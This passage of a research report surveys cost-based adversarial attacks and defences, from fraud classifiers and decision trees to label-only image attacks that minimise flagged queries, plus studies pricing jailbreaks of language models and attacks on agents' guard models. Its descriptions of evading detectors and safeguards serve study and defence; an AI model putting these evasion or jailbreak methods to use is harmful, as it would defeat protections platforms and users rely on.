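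Their exact method expresses the whole game as one optimisation problem, with a variable for each attack that each attacker might choose. To keep the problem manageable, they group the malicious inputs into 100 clusters and add possible attacks only as they become relevant. Even so, the method handles only linear classifiers with dozens of features.

Their second method copes with thousands of features and any type of classifier:

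1. Train a classifier on the data.
2. Compute every attacker's best response to it.
3. Add the responses to the training data, labeled as malicious, and train again.
4. Stop when the attackers produce nothing that isn't already in the data.

An attacker with $60 could get the flagged payment from the first section past the first classifier by spending $22 on a new email domain and card, so the bank adds that version to its training data as fraud and retrains. If the new classifier catches that version but misses one that uses a new device and costs $50, the bank adds that one too. It repeats this until no new evasion costs $60 or less, which took between 5 and 20 rounds in the experiments.

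Defenders had long retrained classifiers on successful attacks, but Li and Vorobeychik showed what this achieves. When the retraining loop stops, the data already contain every attacker's best response to the final classifier. The training loss counts those responses along with all the earlier ones, so it is an upper bound on the loss the classifier would suffer under attack, and minimising it lowers that bound. The proof requires the old attacks to stay in the data, so the guarantee no longer holds if the defender discards them, as some image researchers did when they replaced original examples with altered ones.

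It also requires the true best response, which is NP-hard to find for many attackers. If the defender takes a shortcut, a real attacker may find a better response than the shortcut did. Li and Vorobeychik partly address this by running a quick search from many random starting points, which soon found the best response nearly every time in their tests. Against budgeted attackers, the exact method did much better than the filters of Brückner and Scheffer, and retraining came close to the exact method.

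### Letting the attacker buy half a card

The attack of Kireev and colleagues is too slow for such a loop. Each disguise takes thousands of queries to the classifier, which can take several seconds. At one second each, a single pass through 600,000 payments would take a week, and their training on card fraud makes 400 passes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the image attack that follows the slope of the loss and pulls the result back within a limit, needs only 20 steps per batch of 2,048 examples.

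PGD can't choose between whole devices and cards, though, so Kireev and colleagues change the attacker's problem until it can. First they let the attacker buy fractions. Suppose the payment uses card type A, and types B, C and D cost $20, $35 and $50. One-hot encoding records the card as (1, 0, 0, 0). Training now also accepts mixtures such as (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), at a price of

cheapest available swap × ½ × L_1 distance

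A full swap has an L_1 distance of 2, so it costs $20. The half-and-half mixture costs $10. Because the formula uses the lowest price for every swap, it also gives $20 for a full swap to type D, which actually costs $50.

By design, the relaxed cost never exceeds the real one, so the relaxed attacker can use every disguise within the real attacker's budget, along with many impossible ones. A classifier that withstood all of these disguises would therefore also withstand the real attacker.

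For numeric features, such as income, they set one price for raising the value and another for lowering it. They can also handle some nonlinear prices by rescaling the feature. In the credit-score example, where each purchase moves a score halfway to 1, they record log₂(1 − x) instead of x, so every purchase changes the recorded value by the same amount.

After these changes the affordable set is a weighted L_1 ball. It contains every change d that satisfies

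Σ w_i |d_i| ≤ B

with prices as the weights w_i. The different prices for raising and lowering a value don't complicate this much. Kireev and colleagues prove that pulling a change back within budget never reverses its direction, so the algorithm can see which way each feature moved and use that price.

The last step is the projection. Suppose feature 1 costs $1 per unit and feature 2 costs $2, and a gradient step has moved them by 3 and 4 units. The bill is $11, and the budget is $6. The closest affordable change reduces each movement in proportion to its price:

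λ = (11 − 6) / (1² + 2²) = 1

The change to feature 1 shrinks by 1 × λ = 1 unit, and the change to feature 2 shrinks by 2 × λ = 2 units. This leaves a change of 2 units in each feature, at a total cost of $2 + $4 = $6. If the reduction would be larger than a feature's change, that feature returns to its original value, and the changes to the other features shrink further to remove the remaining excess.

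So the defence is the standard one for image classifiers, with costs used as weights. Kireev and colleagues took the projection almost unchanged from existing work on weighted L_1 balls. Training leaves out much of the detail that makes a cost function richer than a norm, including the separate cost of each swap between categories. Kireev and colleagues use the full costs only when they test a classifier.

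This simplification can greatly distort what an attacker can do. In the card-fraud experiments, a device costs 10 cents, an email domain 20 cents and a card $20. A real attacker with $10 can't buy a card, but the relaxed attacker can buy 48.5% of one after paying for the device and the email domain, and 3.5% even with a budget of $1. The definition also doesn't keep entries between 0 and 1, so the relaxed attacker with $10 could in principle move the device feature 100 times as far as a real swap, although the step size in the published algorithm limits this to about 10 times. Training against this attacker therefore favors a classifier that ignores cheap features almost entirely.

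### A radius for each payment

Utility-bounded training replaces B with each input's own limit, g − τ, or with zero if that is negative. With a margin τ of $50, a $40 payment gets no protection in training, a $200 payment is protected against changes costing up to $150, and a $2,000 payment against changes costing up to $1,950. All three possible changes together cost $20.30, so in practice any payment above $70.30 is protected against every attack and any payment below $50 against none. The classifier can still use the device and the card type to judge small payments, because an attacker who wants a $50 profit would not bother to disguise them.

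### Is a defence better than deleting the features?

Kireev and colleagues compare their defences with an undefended classifier and with one that does not use the features the attacker can change. No attack in the threat model can affect the second classifier, whatever the budget. A defence is worth having only if it is more robust than the first classifier and more accurate than the second.

| Data | Undefended | Changeable features removed | Random guessing |
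|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Card fraud | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

For Twitter bots, removing the features that count likes and retweets stops every attack and lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. A trained defence could improve on that only slightly, so Kireev and colleagues left this data set out of the remaining tests. The result is still useful because it gives a simple fix for bot detectors that had been easy to evade.

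The gap between the two alternatives is 7 points for card fraud and 12.4 for home loans. Attacks harm the loan classifier more because the attacker can change 28 of its 33 features, and the other five predict barely better than guessing.

Within those gaps, the defences worked when the defender's assumptions about the attacker were right. After cost-bounded training, attackers made a profit only if they spent more than the budget the defender had assumed. After utility-bounded training on card fraud, they succeeded only if they would accept a smaller profit than the margin used in training. On home loans, training with a margin below $500,000 didn't fully stop attackers who wanted larger profits than that. Even a margin of $1 million, which protects only loans above that size in training, cut the success rate by 40% with no loss of accuracy, so protecting the largest loans apparently helped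 protect others too.

### The wrong budget and the wrong objective

Training against too small a budget gives a defender little protection. When Kireev and colleagues trained a classifier for a $10 budget and attacked it with $1,000, the attacker made a high profit. Training against too large a budget can reduce accuracy. On card fraud, training against $30 reduced it so much that deleting the three features the attacker could change was the better option. Since $30 pays for changing all three at once, a classifier whose answer no longer depends on those changes is hardly using the features.

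The defender may also be wrong about what the attacker wants:

| Defence | Attacker with a fixed budget | Attacker who wants a profit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-bounded | works up to the assumed budget | helps on card fraud, does little on home loans |
| Utility-bounded | helps on both, more on home loans | works, though less completely on home loans |

The defence is weakest in the top-right cell. A fixed limit gives every loan the same protection, but $4,000 is less than 1% of a $500,000 loan, and someone who stands to gain $500,000 would willingly spend more than that. This explains why the defence did little, but not why the attacker's profit was higher with a $4,000 limit than against the undefended classifier.

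Kireev and colleagues don't test what caused the increase, and the $4,000 limit isn't in their list of training settings. At least two explanations are possible. Training may have made the classifier rely on features that are expensive to change, which attackers of large loans may still be able to afford. Or the increase may come from measuring profit as an average over successful attacks. Suppose attacks on a $100,000 loan and a $500,000 loan both succeed at negligible cost, for an average of $300,000. If the defence stops only the smaller one, the average rises to $500,000, even though the attackers' total falls from $600,000 to $500,000. A bank would care about the total, which the paper doesn't give.

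Under either explanation, a dollar limit can leave the most valuable targets exposed while protecting the rest. Kireev and colleagues recommend utility-bounded training for a defender who doesn't know the attacker's aims. At the same accuracy, it consistently left profit-seeking attackers with less profit than training with a dollar limit did. Against attackers with a fixed budget, neither defence was clearly better.

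That advice depends on the attacker being unable to alter the gain. When Kireev and colleagues let attackers change the payment amount as well, utility-bounded training still made classifiers more robust than no defence, but some classifiers trained with a large margin, which were expected to be weaker, held up better than those trained with a small one. The researchers suggest this happened because training treated the gain as fixed.

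### Decision trees with a running bill

Many companies use decision trees to detect fraud and malware, and PGD can't train those. A tree classifies an input using a series of questions, such as "is the account older than 90 days?" The learning algorithm builds the tree by trying many possible questions and keeping the ones that best separate the classes.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, account for the attacker when choosing a tree's questions. For each feature, they set separate limits on how far an attacker could raise or lower it, with wide limits for easy changes and narrow ones for hard changes. Removing a digital signature from malware is easier than adding one from Microsoft, for instance, so the two directions get different limits. When the algorithm evaluates a question, some training examples lie close enough to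 the threshold for an attacker to push them across. The algorithm places each of these on whichever side makes the question's score worse, then picks the question with the best resulting score. A question about an easily changed feature has many such examples, so it tends to score badly.

They tried 19 versions of this on a detector of spam links on Twitter. The best of the 19 raised the total cost of evasion to 10.6 times what it was with ordinary training, measured with an attack that finds the exact minimum cost. It was also more accurate, and more robust in terms of cost, than trees trained against an L_∞ bound. Wider ranges usually lowered accuracy but didn't always add robustness, so the defender had to search for good settings.

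Kireev and colleagues criticise earlier work on trees for limiting each feature separately, which ignores the total cost. The criticism applies to Chen and colleagues' training method but not to their evaluation, which adds up the costs. It also doesn't apply to *Treant* (2019), by Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, although Kireev and colleagues list it among the methods with separate limits.

*Treant* tracks how much the attacker has spent on each training example. Every example starts at the top of the tree with a cost of 0. If the attacker has to modify an example to send it down a particular branch, the algorithm adds the minimum cost of doing so to the example's total. Further down the tree, it assumes that the attacker has already spent that much.

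*Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2020) describes this kind of attacker as a set of rewriting rules and a budget. Each rule specifies which values it applies to, how far it can move them and what it costs. The attacker can apply the rules in any order and as often as the budget allows. In the paper's example, an attacker with a budget of 10 uses 5 to change the input (6, 8) to (5, 8), which flips the tree's answer. The method turns the tree into an ordinary program, so program-checking tools can look for such attacks. Trees therefore had defences against attackers with a shared budget, and a way to verify them, before Kireev and colleagues brought the idea to neural networks.

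### A test on network traffic

In *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (2026), Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues applied Kireev and colleagues' approach to intrusion detectors on networks of connected devices. These detectors update themselves after every record. The table shows the two that did best after adversarial training, both of which combine many small decision trees. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, then accuracy at the attacker's highest budget.

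| Detector | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Leveraging Bagging | 99.6% / 83.4% | 99.3% / 98.5% |
| Streaming Random Patches | 99.4% / 91.4% | 99.3% / 98.5% |

Three other detectors kept between 93.3% and 96.3% under attack after the same training.

These figures were measured against a very weak attack. It moved one feature at a time by 20% of its range and kept the change only if that change alone caused an error, so it could not find changes that work only in combination. On the payment from the first section, such an attacker would find the $50 device but miss the $22 combination of email and card. Accuracy was identical at every budget from 10% of the features up to all of them, which Nwokoye and colleagues attribute to the limited search, not to robustness.

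The paper also discloses its other limitations. Every change costs one unit, so the cost is the number of features changed. Despite the paper's title, the experiment doesn't measure the attacker's utility, and it doesn't check that an altered record could exist. The detectors had also trained on the records used in the final test. In effect, the experiment measures resistance to a single change of fixed size, close to an L_0 bound of 1. It shows that adversarial training can help detectors of this type against the attack they trained on, but it provides little evidence about attackers who face real prices.

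### Pricing the errors instead

Zhang and Evans also trained classifiers with costs in mind, but they used the harm done by each wrong label to decide how strongly training should guard against it.

Zhang and Evans began with a method that proves, for a given image, that no change within an L_∞ limit can produce a particular wrong label. Ordinary robust training tries to rule out all wrong labels equally, but they added a penalty for each harmful label that the method couldn't rule out, weighted by the harm. The table shows results for handwritten digits with a limit of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error is the share of relevant images without a proof of safety.

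| Mistake to prevent | Error, general training | Error, targeted training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 read as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| any other digit read as 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| any even digit misread | 13.13% | 9.44% |

Training a classifier to concentrate on the mistakes that matter helps more when there are fewer of them, and it hardly changed accuracy on unaltered digits. Another test imitated a forger who wants a cheque to read higher than it should. Harm was measured as the square of the difference between the true digit and the digit read, so reading a 1 as a 9 counted as 64 and reading it as a 2 counted as 1. Targeted training reduced the average harm from 2.245 to 0.947, while the error rate on unaltered digits rose from 3.39% to 3.47%.

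Both this method and utility-bounded training protect some inputs more than others. For a $5,000 fraud, utility-bounded training enlarges the set of disguises that the classifier has to detect, while a harm matrix keeps the same set but gives failure more weight. A matrix has only one entry for each pair of labels, so a bank that sorted payments into "fraud" and "legitimate" would have to treat missing a $15 fraud and missing a $5,000 fraud as equally bad.

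A defender can use both kinds of cost. Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 model already included a cost for changing a message, plus separate weights for how much each message mattered to the filter and to the sender. In their experiments, they set all of those weights equal because they had no figures for them.

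## What does it cost to search for an attack?

In the payment example, the cheapest evasion costs $22 to carry out, the price of a new email domain and a new card. Finding out that this combination works costs extra. Suppose the fraudster knows nothing about the classifier, the bank closes the account behind every payment it flags, and a replacement account costs $15. After the original payment fails, the fraudster tries the new email domain, then the new card, then both together. The first two attempts fail and use up two accounts, so the evasion costs $52, with $22 for the domain and card and $30 for the search. A fraudster who happened to start with the new device would have succeeded on the first attempt for $50.

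A budget can limit the cost of the disguise, the cost of the search, or the sum of the two. The fraudster succeeds with $40 for the disguise alone, but if the same $40 also has to pay for the search, the fraudster can't afford to replace the second closed account. Dalvi et al. and Kireev et al. counted only the cost of the disguise, while Lowd and Meek counted queries separately from the cost of the changed words.

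### Attacks that see only the label

A website that filters uploads usually tells people only whether it accepted their image. Decision-based attacks need only this answer. The attacker starts with one image that the classifier flags and another that passes. The classifier's boundary crosses the line between them, and the attacker finds the crossing by binary search, the repeated halving that Lowd and Meek also used. The attacker then looks for a direction in which the boundary is closer to the flagged image, often by testing many small random changes, and searches again along the new line. The result is an image that passes but looks almost the same as the flagged one.

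The first attack of this kind needed over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and later ones cut the number by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Counting queries is a fair measure of cost if every query costs the attacker the same. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is rarely true of security systems. For example, a social network may suspend an account after a handful of banned images but will accept a thousand holiday photographs.

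Existing attacks don't account for this. The table shows the median number of queries that six attacks needed to get within a set distance of the original image. The classifier sorts photographs into 1,000 ordinary classes, so a query counts as flagged if it returns the label the attacker wants to avoid.

| Attack | Norm | All queries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L_2 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
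| Boundary Attack | L_2 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | L_2 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | L_2 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | L_∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | L_∞ | 328 | 244 (74%) |

### Finding the boundary with one flagged query

Debenedetti and colleagues propose that attackers should minimise

cost = Q_total · c_0 + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where c_0 is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. In most of their tests they set c_0 to zero, so that only flagged queries count.

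Their method comes from a puzzle about dropping eggs from a building to find the highest floor from which a dropped egg won't break. With only one egg, you have to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. Similarly, an attacker can start from the image that passes and move towards the flagged one in small steps until the classifier flags one. If there are 1,000 possible positions for the boundary, binary search takes about ten queries, of which about five are flagged. The step-by-step scan may take up to 1,000 queries, but only one is flagged. A compromise is to take steps of about 32 positions until the first flag, then go back and scan the last stretch one position at a time. That takes two flagged queries and at most about 64 in total.

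Once only flagged queries count, the ranking of the attacks changes. OPT is the least efficient L_2 attack in the table, because it measures the distance to the boundary in many directions where newer attacks make a single yes-or-no test. But a distance measurement now costs one flagged query at most. With step-by-step scans, OPT needs 686 flagged queries, fewer than the 953 of HopSkipJump. The saving requires about 350 times as many unflagged queries as before, or roughly 1.7 million. (Debenedetti and colleagues calculated the effect of full scans from runs of the two-stage version, to save time.)

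The trade-off is better for RayS, which makes few unflagged queries to begin with. On three tasks, its modified version cut flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4 but made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged ones. A two-stage version that also stops measuring once it has found a clear improvement makes 44% fewer flagged queries and 8% fewer unflagged ones than the original.

Debenedetti and colleagues also attacked a commercial detector of adult images. The original RayS attack needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged. The modified version needed 311, but only 79 were flagged. If a site allows seven violations per account, the original would need 25 accounts and the modified version 12. These account numbers are calculated, because the detector was a paid service that charged the same for every image and banned nobody. The researchers took the limit of seven from Meta's rules, under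 which the seventh violation brings only a one-day restriction, so a patient attacker would need fewer accounts than they estimate.

An attacker can avoid flagged queries altogether by preparing the image on a substitute classifier and submitting only the finished image, but such attacks succeed less often. Training the substitute on the real classifier's answers would improve it but would require sending images that the real classifier flags.

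### When cheap queries add up

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that unflagged queries are only nearly free. Their example is the platform X, where a user can post up to 2,400 times a day and, they assume, is suspended after about ten violations. An attack with 100 flagged queries uses up 10 accounts. A million unflagged queries in the same attack take about 400 accounts, if the attacker opens a new one whenever an account reaches its daily limit.

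Debenedetti and colleagues' figures support this objection. Their modified HopSkipJump makes about 610 flagged queries, compared with 953 for the original attack, but it also makes about 1.1 million unflagged ones. Under the limits on X, the modified attack would need about 470 accounts, while the original would need about 95.

The attacker could instead reuse the same accounts the next day. Ten accounts can post 24,000 times a day, so a million queries would take six weeks. The relative cost of a flagged query therefore depends on how long the attacker is willing to wait. An account can make 240 unflagged queries for each flagged one in one day, and nearly 1,000 in four days. Debenedetti and colleagues allow the attacker a few days and put the ratio between 1,000 and 10,000.

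Salmani and colleagues leave this ratio open. They call it c* and minimise

total cost = N_flagged · c* + N_unflagged

Older attacks correspond to c* = 1, and those of Debenedetti and colleagues to c* = ∞. Assigning every flag the same cost is a simplification, because an attacker may lose nothing for the first nine violations on an account and then lose the account on the tenth. The average cost per flag is a reasonable estimate over hundreds of queries, but it is too high for an attacker who needs only five.

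### Splitting the interval by price

Their search tests the point that divides the interval in the ratio 1 : c*, with the short piece next to the image that passes, whereas binary search tests the midpoint. The search continues in the long piece if the test passes and in the short piece if the classifier flags it. The table shows the first test on a line of 100 steps, assuming the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere on the line.

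| c* | First test at step | Chance of a flag | Expected cost of this test | Expected cost of testing step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 20 | 20% | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 10% | 1.8 | 5 |
| 99 | 1 | 1% | 1.98 | 50 |

When c* = 1, the two pieces are equal and the search is a binary search. As c* grows, the first piece shrinks until, at c* = 99 on this line, it is a single step and the search becomes the step-by-step scan. Between these values, the ratio balances the expected cost of a flag against that of a pass. With c* = 9, a flag has a 10% chance and costs 9, and a pass has a 90% chance and costs 1, so each contributes 0.9 to the expected cost.

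A cautious test also reveals less, so the search needs more of them. Salmani and colleagues prove that the expected cost is still lower overall. If the search has to locate the boundary to within a fraction τ of the line (here τ is a precision, not the profit margin of earlier sections), the expected cost grows no faster than

c* · log(1/τ) / log(c* + 1)

The cost of binary search grows as c* · log(1/τ), so the improvement is a factor of about log(c* + 1), up to a constant. In the paper's own test with c* = 1,000, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much.

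They also write that the 1 : c* split minimises the expected cost, but this is only approximately true. On a line of ten steps with c* = 4, their rule tests step 2 first and has an average cost of 7.5. Testing step 3 first can lower this to 7.4. Binary search averages between 7.9 and 9.1, depending on how it rounds.

Most decision-based attacks use far more queries to choose a direction than to search along it. HopSkipJump, for example, tests random points around a spot on the boundary, and the classifier flags about half of them. Salmani and colleagues shift the centre of these points slightly into the passing side, so that fewer are flagged, and give each flagged point more weight to compensate. If 90% of the points pass, a flagged point counts nine times as much as an unflagged one.

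The next table gives the median L_2 distance between the original and altered images after HopSkipJump reaches a fixed total query cost, first in its usual form and then with both modifications.

| c* | Total spent | Original attack | Modified attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 2.24 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 2.77 | 2.39 |
| 100 | 150,000 | 4.66 | 2.16 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 23.72 | 12.28 |

When a flagged query costs only two or five times as much as an unflagged one, the gain is small. Salmani and colleagues report improvements of up to 40%, which matches what the new way of choosing directions achieved alone at the two higher costs. Adding the new search improved most results further. Their modified attacks also beat the stealthy HopSkipJump of Debenedetti and colleagues at c* = 10,000 and 100,000, and did so even when only flagged queries counted.

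The 40% is the reduction in the size of the change to the image at the same search cost. The change is measured only by its L_2 distance and has no cost assigned to it. Kireev and colleagues instead assigned a cost to every change but none to the search. An attacker who has to buy cards and also loses accounts would need to count both kinds of cost in one budget.

Both teams also assume that the site judges each query separately. As with the multi-line search, a defender who compares successive queries could recognise the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues mention such monitoring but leave it out of their cost model. Monitoring would raise the cost of unflagged queries, which the step-by-step scan relies on most.

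### Spreading preparation over many targets

The image attacks above start again for each image. Other attacks need a large effort once and little afterwards, like the word lists that Lowd and Meek's spammers could add to any message. For these,

cost per target = online cost + offline cost / number of targets

where the offline cost is the one-off preparation and the online cost recurs with each target. If the fraudster who lost $30 in closed accounts can use the email and card trick on ten similar payments, the search adds $3 to each. If the bank retrains its classifier after the first payment, the search adds the full $30.

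*S1-EC* (Wang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) measured both parts. Its targets were small, fast models that make routine decisions inside AI agents, such as which tool to use or whether to allow an action. The attacker used a language model to practise on 50 sample tasks from each of four benchmarks, kept a record of what worked, and then made a single attempt at each new task. The study counted effort in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. The last column shows a rival attack that does no preparation and tries repeatedly on each task.

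| Benchmark | Preparation | New tasks | Online, per task | With preparation, per task | Rival, per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecisionRobust | 113,000 | 200 | 954 | 1,519 | 1,896 |
| R-Judge | 78,000 | 195 | 665 | 1,065 | 836 |
| WildGuardTest | 95,000 | 200 | 918 | 1,393 | 1,257 |
| InjecAgent | 53,000 | 300 | 211 | 388 | 790 |

Preparation took 339,000 tokens in total. Averaged over the benchmarks, the attack used 687 tokens per task online and 1,091 with preparation included, compared with 1,195 for this rival and 1,820 for another. The attack therefore used 43% fewer tokens than its closest rival if preparation is excluded, but only 9% fewer if it is included.

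On R-Judge and WildGuardTest, the prepared attack cost more than its rival. It would have broken even after about 460 tasks on R-Judge and 280 on WildGuardTest, more than Wang and colleagues had available. But it succeeded on 72% of tasks on average, compared with 28% for the rival, so it cost much less per success. Wang and colleagues may also have used more practice tasks than they needed, since the success rate on DecisionRobust rose from 36% with none to 61% with ten, but only to 70.5% with fifty.

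Preparation also helps less when the target changes. On WildGuardTest, a record built from R-Judge raised the success rate from 51% to 57%, while one built from WildGuardTest's own practice tasks raised it to 65%.

These token counts cover only the attacker's language model, so an attack built from fixed templates has a count of zero, however many queries it sends to its target.

### Queries, computing, dollars and hours

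A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Rewording a request takes almost no effort, so nearly all of the attacker's cost is in the search. Researchers usually report a success rate within a fixed number of attempts, which counts a success on the first attempt the same as one on the last. Several recent studies also measure the effort, each in its own unit.

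The simplest way to measure the search for an attack is to count queries. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives a jailbreak a score of 1 if it works on the first query and deducts more with each additional query, up to 20%. This deduction is so small that the score still depends mostly on how often attacks succeed. A model that always yields on the last permitted query scores 0.8, so it appears more vulnerable than a model that scores 0.7 because it yields immediately to 70% of requests and never to the rest.

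*TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per request by the success rate to get the expected effort per success. If attackers average 10 queries per request on an undefended model and succeed half the time, each success takes 20 queries. If a defence raises the average to 30 queries and lowers the success rate to 10%, each success takes 300 queries, so a jailbreak requires 15 times as much effort. The result depends partly on when the tester gives up, because failed attempts add to the effort. If no attempt succeeds, the formula has no finite answer.

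Attacks are hard to compare by number of queries, since one attack may do heavy calculations between queries and another none. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) therefore counts computing operations and plots the success rate against them. This is the curve from the report's first section, with computing in place of dollars. The computing needed to break a model varied up to about fivefold between types of harmful request. Model size affected gradient-based attacks far more than template-based ones, which need little computing.

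In *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues estimated the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which they defined as one that works on more than 75% of test requests in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. A random search over known methods found one for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the researchers could give only a lower bound for those models. They reported that the cost varied more than a hundredfold between models, which implies a bound of more than $5,800 for the most resistant one.

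An attacker pays these sums once to find a jailbreak and can then reuse it. If a $58 jailbreak works for 1,000 requests before the developer blocks it, the search adds less than 6 cents to the cost of each request. When several models could help, the attacker can choose the cheapest one to jailbreak, so the lowest price matters most. The test excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses. Such attacks might find a jailbreak for less, or find one where the random search failed.

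Expert labour is the other large expense. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the institute, gives the times as 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one. At a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, the expense rises from about $17 to $700. The comparison covers only certain types of request, and the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. Davies also reports that models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks, and credits the improvements to developers' work on safeguards.

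None of these units converts neatly into another. Work that takes an expert seven hours might take a beginner months, and a count of queries or computing operations does not include the loss of an account when a developer closes it after too many refused requests.

### Do AI agents make the search cheaper?

AI can replace some of the labour. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a language model wrote and refined the attacks, so a person didn't have to work on each target. The average success rate was 72% with one attacker model and 61% with another. A search over fixed templates, with no language model, did better than the AI-written attacks on InjecAgent, where it succeeded on 96% of tasks and they succeeded on 87%. On the other three benchmarks, the template search succeeded on between 14% and 35% of tasks.

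Timm and colleagues found that experts who chose how to combine the known methods needed far fewer attempts per universal jailbreak than the random search did. On Grok 4.5, 385 of the experts' 500 attempts succeeded, compared with 63 of 1,000 in the random search. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 231 of 500 and 18 of 1,000. The $58 and $278 costs are for the random search and don't include an expert's pay. The experts also found nothing that worked on the two most resistant models.

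Random search is a weak baseline for automation, and neither study compared an AI agent with a human expert on the same target. The evidence so far is that language models make each additional attempt cheap. Neither study measured how much of the expert's advantage an agent could reproduce, or at what price.

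## Where do cost estimates come from, and how far can they be trusted?

The main objection to cost-based models is that defenders don't know attackers' costs. A bank can test how its classifier reacts to a new card, but it has to guess what the thief paid for that card. Researchers have looked up prices on illicit markets, estimated how long each change takes, or asked experts to rank changes from easy to hard.

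### A price list and its sources

Kireev and colleagues set a price for every feature that their attackers could change, and an appendix explains how they arrived at each one.

| Data | Change | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | one more like or retweet per tweet | $0.025 | darknet market prices |
| Twitter bots | one more tweet or reply | $2 | darknet market prices |
| Card fraud | device type | $0.10 | assumption: software makes this easy |
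| Card fraud | email domain | $0.20 | assumption: a new address takes longer and is hard to automate |
| Card fraud | card type | $20 | darknet price of a card |
| Home loans | email, day or hour of application, two similar details | $0.10 | assumption: negligible effort |
| Home loans | income | $1 per extra $1 | assumption, to include a numeric feature |
| Home loans | phone details | $10 | darknet price of a SIM card |
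| Home loans | car, property, address and job details | $100 | assumption: applicants can change the papers temporarily |
| Home loans | education, family status, children | $1,000 | assumption: a forged document or a permanent change |
| Home loans | credit score | $10,000 per purchase | assumption, based on credit piggybacking |

Market prices support the cost figures for Twitter and the stolen card. For home loans, they cover only the four phone features among the 28 features the attacker can change. Kireev and colleagues call the scenarios hypothetical and say they chose the two largest prices "for the sake of an example".

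Some entries also scale cost incorrectly. Under the income rule, overstating a salary by $20,000 costs $20,000, but a forged payslip would presumably cost the same whatever salary it showed. The Twitter feature is the average number of likes per tweet, and its entry assigns a cost of 2.5 cents to raising that average by one. On an account with 1,000 tweets, that takes 1,000 likes, which would cost $25 at 2.5 cents per like.

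### What fake accounts and likes sell for

Newer measurements make it possible to check some of these figures. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) bought fake engagement on seven platforms in late 2025. They paid €252 for 37,814 likes, 17,553 comments, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views. Even if the whole €252 had gone on likes, each would have cost about two-thirds of a euro cent, roughly a third of the price that Kireev and colleagues assumed. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* quotes an older figure, from 2022/2023, of €10 for 10,000 likes, which is less than a twentieth of the assumed price.

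Not all purchased likes last, though. On X, formerly Twitter, 43% of the fake engagement remained after four weeks, so a customer who wanted 100 lasting likes would have had to buy about 230. This more than doubles the effective price, but it is probably still below 2.5 US cents.

The best price data is for fake accounts. Most sites text a code to anyone who opens an account, and vendors with racks of SIM cards sell these verifications in bulk. The Cambridge index records their prices every day for more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price of a verification over the year to July 2025 was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia. The price in Japan was about 60 times the price in Russia.

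A working account can cost more than the listed price because verification can fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%. If both charged 26 cents, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first vendor and less than 30 cents from the second. Much of the difference came from the kind of SIM, because platforms now block many virtual numbers.

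Prices also change over time. In the 30 days before national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. Vendors stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025, after Russia banned account registration by third parties. A bank or platform using these prices would have to keep updating them. It should also look for the lowest price of a verification that reliably works, whereas the index gives an average weighted by each vendor's stock.

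### Do attackers respond to prices?

Cost-based models assume that higher prices deter attackers. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in about 28,000 internet domains that criminals had registered for phishing. Each dollar of discount was associated with 49% more malicious registrations. A one-dollar reduction in the ordinary retail price was associated with only 6.6% more, according to slides presented at RIPE 90, a meeting of network operators. The average malicious domain cost $4.71, compared with $8.62 for a legitimate one.

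These are correlations, but they fit the idea that phishers shop around. Registrars that let customers register domains or create accounts automatically had 401% more malicious domains, a far larger difference than the one for a dollar's discount. Automation saves labour, and a list of domain prices doesn't include that saving.

Nosyk and colleagues also report that spammers moved to other domains after the registry for China's .cn domains tightened its rules and raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10. Raising the price of one option increases the MAC only until another option becomes cheaper, so a defender needs to know the prices of the alternatives too.

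### Ranking changes instead of pricing them

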